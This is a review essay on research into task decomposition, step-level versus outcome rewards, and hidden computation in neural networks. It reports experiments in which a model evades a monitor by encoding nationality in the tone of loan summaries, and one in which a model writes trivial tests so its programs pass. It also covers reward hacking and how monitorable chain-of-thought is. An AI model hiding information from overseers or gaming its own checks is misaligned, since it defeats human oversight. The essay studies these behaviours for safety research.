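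DISC also did better for the same number of tokens, so some of its gain came from how it chose the cuts. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, Light and colleagues report that accuracy rose by more than 85% with ten samples, but by 33% when both methods were allowed the same number of tokens. Much of the larger gain therefore came from extra computation. They add in their slides, *Dynamic decomposition Improves Inference Scaling (DISC)*, that accepting cuts at random worked less well than using z.

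By the standards of factored cognition, this is a weak kind of decomposition, because every continuation sees the whole problem and everything DISC has kept so far. In a problem about the area of a rectangle, one piece was the single word "which". The word was a turning point for the model, but someone who hadn't seen the rest of the problem couldn't work on it as a subtask. DISC also needs a way to score finished solutions, and for the programming problems it normally used the real tests.

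### Models that write their own tree

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system much closer to what Ought had in mind. It stores a long input as a variable in a Python session. The top model receives only the text's length and its opening. It writes code to search the text, split it and call another model on the pieces, if necessary thousands of times in a loop. Each call receives a piece and the instructions the top model wrote for it. The results go into other variables, and the top model receives only short extracts of what it prints.

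Recursion depth is the number of levels of delegation. At depth 0 the top model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can, and at greater depths the models it calls can divide their own pieces further. The table shows scores in percent, with GPT-5 as the top model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini at the levels below.

| System | Questions about 1,000 documents | Questions about code | A judgment on every line | A judgment on every pair of lines |
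|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 24 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 88 | 58 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 62 | 56 | 58 |
| Depth 2 | 92 | 66 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 92 | 58 | 58 | 76 |

For the documents and the code, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model, since depth 0 did nearly as well as the rest. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit into its context, so that score doesn't measure how well it reasons.

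When the task needed a judgment on every line, delegating those judgments to separate calls raised GPT-5's score by 20 points over the Python session alone. The text fit into GPT-5's context, and without delegation GPT-5 scored higher by reading it directly than by using the Python session. Code can count lines but can't easily classify them by meaning, and at depth 0 Qwen3-Coder had to rely on keywords. On pairs of lines, delegation raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, while the average cost per question fell from 69 cents at depth 0 to 33 cents at depth 1. That improvement didn't come from spending more, although cost is only a rough measure of computation when the calls go to a cheaper model.

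Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on pairs of lines but not reliably elsewhere. On single lines, the difference between 56% and 58% is one question, because the test had only 50. Deeper trees could also lower scores, as with Qwen3-Coder, which scored 48% on single lines at depth 1 and 26% at depth 2. It often made syntax errors in its code, and the models it called added more when they wrote code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls, broken output formats and a sharp increase in tokens when models could recurse more deeply.

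The top model's job can be learned separately. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 recordings of a larger model doing that job on unrelated tasks, and the smaller model's scores improved by a median of 28%. They focused on the top model because they thought answering a delegated question takes much the same ability as ordinary reasoning. Part of what the smaller model learned was to make fewer mistakes in its code.

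The designs that followed can isolate the solvers even more strictly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the scheme that Yang and colleagues analysed, in which each call sees only its own context.

### Which tasks gained

Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that are each made up of smaller ones that depend on each other. They tested GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive model that had to work out how to divide the problems itself, and then with hints from the researchers about how to divide them. The table gives the percentage solved.

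| System | Chess | Logic | Chemistry | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 36.6 | 53.6 | 37 | 40.4 | 26 |
| Recursive, finds its own division | 93 | 86.7 | 50 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Recursive, with hints | 99 | 99 | 52 | 46 | 32 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to organise the work itself than when it answered directly. With the hints it did better than GPT-5.2 alone, so it could carry out a division of the work that it had failed to find. The large gains in chess and logic are harder to interpret, because a program can search through chess moves without delegating anything, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test at depth 0.

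Across these experiments, decomposition helped most when the task already had visible parts, such as paragraphs, lines of data or trivia questions, which a model can handle one at a time without any insight. It helped least, or did harm, when the steps depended on each other and the model had to identify them itself, as in competition mathematics. A plan from someone else made a large difference on those same problems. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may find divisions that it missed.

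Most of the solvers were given the whole question, so their results are poor evidence of how well solvers work with only part of it. Ought's paragraph-by-paragraph question answering and the recursive models are better evidence, since a single call often received only a small part of the text. Both did well on reading tasks, where someone can judge a paragraph without knowing much about the rest of the text.

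## Training experiments: rewarding each step or only the result

When researchers split a task among models that are already trained, they change only what each call receives. Training also changes the models, so rewarding the final result can change what each step does.

### A summary with a hidden message

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a two-step task. A language model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application, leaving out the nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

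With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a good decision also trains the rewriting step. The model learned to make better decisions than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise because the information was in the tone. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model described as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". In this data, the right decision was to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one.

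This is a small factored system with a narrow context and an interface that anyone can read. Ought had warned in 2022 that training on final results could make the parts drift in this way. The monitor may not have caused the disguise, though. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality, probably because it was reluctant to mention it even before training.

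### Learning without correct answers

Amplification avoids this problem by not rewarding final results. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model X receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to output where an item ends up after up to 63 rearrangements. The hand-written algorithm that replaced the human could look up the effect of only one rearrangement at a time. To answer a question about 13 rearrangements, it queries X for the item's position after 6, queries X again for where an item in that position ends up after 6 more, and looks up the effect of the last one.

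X was never given independently worked-out correct answers to long questions. It still learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues consulted their algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. They expect that learning to divide a problem will often be much easier than learning to solve it, although realistic tasks would need far more examples than these.

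The result supports part of the competence claim. Given a good decomposition, a model can learn from it to answer the whole question, and small errors at each level don't necessarily make the answers at higher levels wrong.

The experiment gives less support to the safety claim. In another task, X must find the first step on the shortest route between two points in a network. The algorithm passes the same question back to X, gets a second suggestion either from X or by picking a random neighbour, and keeps the one that X estimates to be closer to the destination. In HCH, forwarding a question unchanged would go on forever. Here it works because X always answers at once, and each round of training improves its answers a little. Training therefore compares candidates repeatedly, and X learns to output the winners. After training, X receives the whole network and answers immediately. The experiment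 measured only whether X's answers were right, so it doesn't show whether X had learned to search for them.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied a related method to summarising whole books, a task that people care about. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarised each group. It usually took two more rounds to produce a single summary of the entire book. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level to help with continuity.

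People wrote example summaries and later chose the better of two that the model had written. They checked each summary only against the text it summarised, either a passage from the book or a set of lower-level summaries. Each summary earned its own reward, and no reward passed from one to another, so the model had no incentive to hide anything in a passage summary for use in higher-level summaries. The method also saved a great deal of work, because a person took more than 13 hours to read and summarise a book, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

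Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it hadn't seen in training. On a scale from 1 to 7, over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of full books also scored lower than the model's work on any single kind of subtask, because mistakes accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries.

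Some meaning disappeared at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". Other details disappeared because no single passage made them look important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. A chapter summary may also leave out small signs of growing love or resentment because each seems minor, even if together they are what the book is about.

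The model's summaries were also inconsistent about characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one summary, the crash also killed her best friend, Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo was at a wedding.

The rewards could do little about such mistakes. A rater who has read only the passage may find nothing wrong with "her hand in marriage", and a final summary that is faithful to mistaken summaries deserves a good rating. Wu and colleagues wanted to let people consult the book as well, but their models could read only short texts. They could also have rewarded the passage summaries based on the rating of the final summary, which might have taught the model which details matter later. But this would also have given the model the incentive that produced the coded loan summaries.

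More training on the upper levels didn't help either. A model trained only on the opening passages and one summary of their summaries did about as well on complete books as one trained on entire trees. The last model trained on entire trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why. But they found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarised was confusing.

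The model also used information from outside its small context. When Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a *Harry Potter* book, including the villain Voldemort, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort" because it had memorized the original. A developer who withholds part of a task therefore can't assume that the model lacks that information.

### Right answers with wrong steps

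The two kinds of reward are easier to compare in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer while people check the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared them in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. One version of the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Another wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer, whatever the steps were.

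Some versions also used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained one kind on whether final answers were right, and another on people's judgments of the steps. The last column of the table shows the percentage of correctly answered problems where people found at least one faulty step.

| What the solver learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (%) | Faulty steps (%) |
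|---|---|---|---|
| People's solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| People's solutions | reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| People's solutions | reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Final answers | reward model trained on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | reward model trained on final answers | 13.8 | 5.5 |

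With a majority vote, the two solvers got almost the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on final answers more often reached them through bad reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model correctly answered 12, after explaining that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues picked this example for being bad. The gap in faulty steps is uncertain. The figures would be 4.8% and 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 18% and 31.7% if one was enough.

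A reward model trained only on final answers was nearly as good at avoiding faulty steps as one trained on people's judgments. Its scores matched those judgments 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the answer. By contrast, if a system earns high ratings by manipulating its users, training on those ratings will teach it to manipulate.

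This is modest evidence that rewarding only results leaves bad reasoning uncorrected, which bears on the safety claim. It is also mildly encouraging for the competence claim, because learning from steps didn't make the answers worse. But learning from steps took more human work, since a written solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer only a few.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They hired people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and used the labels to train a reward model based on GPT-4. They scored each solution by multiplying the reward model's probabilities that each step was right. A solution with nine steps at 99% and one at 10% scores about 9%, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. When the reward model chose among many solutions to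 each of 500 competition problems, it chose one with the right answer 78.2% of the time.

On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. This comparison is less fair because the two reward models learned from different solutions. But step labels also gave better results when Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model instead of people to provide the labels.

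However, they didn't train the solver to maximize the reward model's scores. A reward model that is good at choosing among ordinary attempts may still miss some kinds of errors, and a solver trained against it for long enough is likely to learn to produce solutions with those errors.

### Rewarding a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to keep a model from exploiting such weaknesses over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

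r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

The second term is why the loan model learned to write coded summaries. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces it and maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

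In one experiment, a model first wrote ten tests for a small programming task and then wrote the program. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose the program should count the vowels in a word. Tests that expect 0 for "sky", "rhythm" and "dry" are all correct, but a program that always returns 0 passes them. Suppose also that any correct set of tests gets a reward of 1, and that the program written next gets 1 with easy tests but only 0.6 with varied ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so easy tests lead to a total of 2 and varied tests to 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making them easy.

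In the experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same answer, followed by programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, even though both methods used the same rewards. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only the one with ordinary training learned to rely on them. The setting was somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

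MONA lowers the measured reward almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise the total. That loss didn't matter in this experiment, where the measure was misleading, but it does matter when the measure is right. For example, top players first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who can't foresee the value of such a move won't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues think a model trained with MONA could still do better than people, but they don't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and fix reward hacking.

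The protection also depends on approval being a forecast, made without seeing the outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the decision that copy made. The rewriting model soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

Many step-level rewards in mathematics work in a similar way. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often judge a step by its eventual results instead, according to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). For example, a program could have the model finish a solution 16 times from a given step and score that step 75% if 12 attempts reach the right answer. This method rewards every step but still favours whatever leads to the measured result, so it lacks MONA's protection.

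MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge, so the method still depends on how finely a task can be divided. Although MONA removes a reward for scheming across steps, a model that already had its own goals, like the hypothesised mesa-optimisers, might scheme anyway.

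### What reasoning models learned from

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, the most influential reasoning model with a published training method, mainly by rewarding correct final answers (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). An early version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Simple rules checked its mathematical answers, and test cases checked its programs.

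For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and training adjusted it according to

(reward of this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The whole text of an answer shares one score, so training also reinforces a mistaken step if the final result is right.

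Despite this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had left out human solutions because it suspected they would keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

Rewarding correct answers produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek began training with thousands of examples in a more natural style. After this stage, the model's AIME score was only 59%, which DeepSeek attributed to having too few examples. Further training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made it slightly less accurate.

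DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models early in the R1 project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of R1, gives the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. A learned reward model also leads to reward hacking and has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process.

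The difficulties with defining and judging steps count against the competence claim, because they suggest that much useful reasoning doesn't come in pieces that someone can assess separately. But reward hacking is a reason to prefer fixed rules to learned judges, not to reward results rather than steps, since it also led DeepSeek to avoid learned judges of final answers for reasoning tasks. Rewarding steps that a program can check, such as lines of a proof in Lean, would avoid the problem.

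DeepSeek also rewarded R1 partly for its reasoning. The reward model for harmlessness read the reasoning as well as the final answer, while the one for helpfulness read only the final answer. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

The developers of other leading models have published less. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) noted that the details of how o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 had learned to reason were unknown. Later research gives indirect evidence of their methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that rewards for final results are common in mathematics, coding, games and simulations because they require few resources when a program can check the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that such rewards are hard to cheat if the checker is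 sound, but don't show which steps were useful.

Other researchers still work on step rewards, usually combined with outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a judge on a small number of step labels and many final answers. The judge tracks whether each step breaks the argument or repairs an earlier mistake, so it can learn about the steps from the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding steps can also make reasoning needlessly long. By MONA's standard, training a judge on outcomes loses part of the safety benefit, even if it makes the judge more accurate.

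R1 shows that, for problems with checkable answers, developers can get strong reasoning without dividing the work or paying anyone to judge the steps. Its success doesn't show that hard problems are hard to split, since the model often works in steps, but it writes them in one long text where each step can draw on everything before it. R1-Zero was close to the opposite of the mostly process-based systems that Ought had hoped for.

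Rewarding each step is more likely to help on tasks where nobody can check the result quickly. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on examples from people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A choice between two transit systems is even harder to check. But someone would have to judge the steps of that decision too, and the book summaries show that a judge can approve a step that looks fine on its own but is wrong in context.

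## Experiments on what a model computes within one step

When a model answers a small question in one call, it may apply a learned rule or first compare several plans, and the answer can look the same either way. Researchers have tried to find out which it does by looking for plans inside networks. They have mostly studied games, where they can work out a good plan themselves and then check whether the network contains it.

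### The square where the rook will go

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a hand-coded tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The network takes a single position and gives a probability for every legal move. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many parameters as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2.

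To find positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate needs some information about h4, even though the rook won't move there until White's next turn.

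Leela keeps a separate set of internal values for each square, so the researchers could test one square at a time with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing one piece, that changed Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but in one layer they replaced the values for one square with those from the changed position. If the winning move became much less likely, Leela's choice depended on information stored at that square.

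The square where the third move ends, h4 in this puzzle, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its values in layer 10 lowered the winning move's probability from 50% to 13% on average. The most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the changed square and the one where the first move ends, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

One part of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers like the ones in this part, and in more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one number in this part to zero was equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to 18% or less. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula for extracting a fact from a network's internal values. In puzzles where Leela had found a single best line, the probe predicted the right third move 92% of the time.

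These experiments followed one good line of moves per puzzle, so they don't show that the network compared that line with others, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network represents several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. A network that represents several lines is closer to searching, though it might still choose among them by a rule of thumb.

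Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles where the right move appears partway through Leela's network but isn't its final choice. It concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead.

### Boxes and rhymes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class that also contains the long two-player games described earlier.

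Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no search program. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries internal values from one move to the next. They found that these values contain a plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences those actions.

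At the start of a level, the network often walks in circles. Its plan gets longer and better during the first few steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training encourages the circling because it gives the network more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites a finding that the success rate rises by 4.7% when the network receives the first position ten times before playing. It also reports that the network plans using sets of internal values, laid out like the maze, some of which record where the network is likely to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later.

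Someone who saw only the moves would think the circling was wasted effort. A factored system can prevent this kind of planning across steps by starting every call with a fresh context, so no internal values carry over, but this doesn't prevent planning within a call.

Language models can plan within a call too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green".

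This is a short plan with at least two candidates, for a task that looks from outside like choosing one word at a time. As in the chess experiments, the researchers knew where to look, because a rhyme has only a few plausible endings and each is a single word.

### Strong chess without a search program

Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network to imitate the evaluations of a chess program that uses search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which compares its own chess network with the DeepMind network, says the DeepMind network reached grandmaster strength without search.

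"Without search" here means that no program outside the network explored possible future positions, which leaves open how the network arrives at its judgments. Leela's policy network also plays without outside help, yet it looks ahead. According to Jenner and colleagues, it is at least as strong as DeepMind's network. We can't tell from playing strength whether a network only has excellent rules of thumb or also works through a few moves internally. Someone would have to repeat the patching experiments on DeepMind's network to find out which it does.

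The result shows how much a single step can replace. The tree of chess solvers described earlier records every comparison, but a network trained on the results of such a search produces its judgment in one step, without a record of the comparisons behind it. Vendrov had expected policy networks like AlphaZero's not to search internally. The evidence from Leela makes that less likely for tactical puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

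### How long a chain fits into one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind Leela and nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. In a single pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. An ordinary language model can return a late layer's result to the bottom of the stack only by writing it as a token and reading it back. A chain of reasoning too long for one pass therefore has to be written out partly as text.

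*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a system can carry out between one readable step and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. For example, adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of 10, because 512 pairs can be added at once, then 256, and so on.

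Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths for Google's Gemma 3 models of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the calculated depth. The true depths may be lower, since there may be a shallower way to compute the same function.

The limit applies to long chains and hardly restricts how many candidates a network can compare at once. Picking the best of 1,024 scored options also takes a depth of only 10. A shallow network could therefore search broadly a few moves ahead, and Leela's 15 layers are enough for some look-ahead. A developer can't rule out all search within a step just by keeping the network shallow, unless it is very shallow.

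Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different definition of a simple operation:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and S is the length of the context. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds only 60 to the depth, but doubling the number of layers doubles it.

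Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among the openly available models that write out their reasoning, and depth had grown slowly in recent years. Changes in design could raise it much faster. In one proposed design, the model feeds its internal values back into itself instead of writing a token. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times in a row, its depth would be about 5 million. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing each token, so its depth grows with the number of loops.

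In this measure, Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count written reasoning as readable if the model originally learned to write from human text, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand what the model writes.

### Half an hour of mathematics without a word

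What models can do without writing has improved much faster than their depth has grown. The usual measure is a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes when it had to answer mathematics problems immediately. The horizon had been doubling about every nine months. (The human times were themselves estimates by Opus 4.5.)

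At that rate, reaching half an hour would have taken more than two years, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached it in under one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

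*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 kinds of task and arrived at a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary task sets lasting from 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the real sets, so the tests contained too few long tasks to show where it would fail. Adding them lowered one estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The same calculation gives a minute and a half for tasks Astra completes 80% of the time instead of 50%.

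The individual scores don't need that assumption. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right without writing any reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

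Astra improved most on abstract patterns and chess, and much less on Sudoku, where hard puzzles require many deductions in sequence.

Subramani tested sequences of this kind with newly written questions. One asked which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. A model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital furthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%.

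Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions Astra missed would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes to answer. Astra's half-hour horizon in mathematics therefore doesn't mean it can silently do every task that takes a person half an hour.

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra reuses its layers in a loop, and that OpenAI researchers objected to the alarm this caused among safety researchers. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, argued that looping adds hidden computation much as making a model larger does. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than one would expect from the depth,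 because running the layers again gives the model another chance to look up a fact it needs.

Depth can't be the only cause of better reasoning without writing, because better training can get more useful computation out of the same number of layers. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with prediction.

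Models can also use meaningless text to do more computation. Adding spaces to the prompt didn't help GPT-3 with arithmetic in the experiments described earlier, but *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that filler helps newer models. When Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, putting a string of counting numbers before the answer raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. With 500 such numbers, Astra gained about 12 points on competition mathematics. The numbers give the model more places to work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of operations. As with the Sokoban network's circling, a step that looks empty can still be useful for computing.

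Ought's thought experiment gave each solver 15 minutes and assumed that people could read what the solvers passed to each other. In mathematics at least, a model can now solve half the problems that would take a person 15 minutes, using one call and writing down only the answer.

### Subquestions in fresh contexts

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, which it may not do. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether factored cognition makes written reasoning more faithful, using an Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

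One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model works through this in one text. With factored decomposition, it first writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. Finally, it chooses an answer after seeing the original question again with all the subanswers. A third method also uses subquestions but keeps everything in one context.

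Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, covering multi-step factual reasoning, elementary science and common misconceptions. They tested the faithfulness of the model's reasoning in three ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much the answer depended on the missing part. They planted mistakes in the reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. They added misleading context, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

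| Test | Answer at once | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by planted mistakes (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading context (points) | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

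The model relied most on its written reasoning when it answered each subquestion in a fresh context. Misleading hints from the user then lowered its score by only 3.6 points. The separation seems to have helped, because answering the subquestions in a single context left the model more open to misleading hints than ordinary reasoning did. In a fresh context, the model doesn't see the user's hint and so can't be swayed by it.

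Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning, losing about two thirds of what that reasoning had gained over answering at once. On the science questions, it got 85.7% right, compared with 88% for answering at once. Those questions may have few natural parts, so dividing them would mainly take away useful context.

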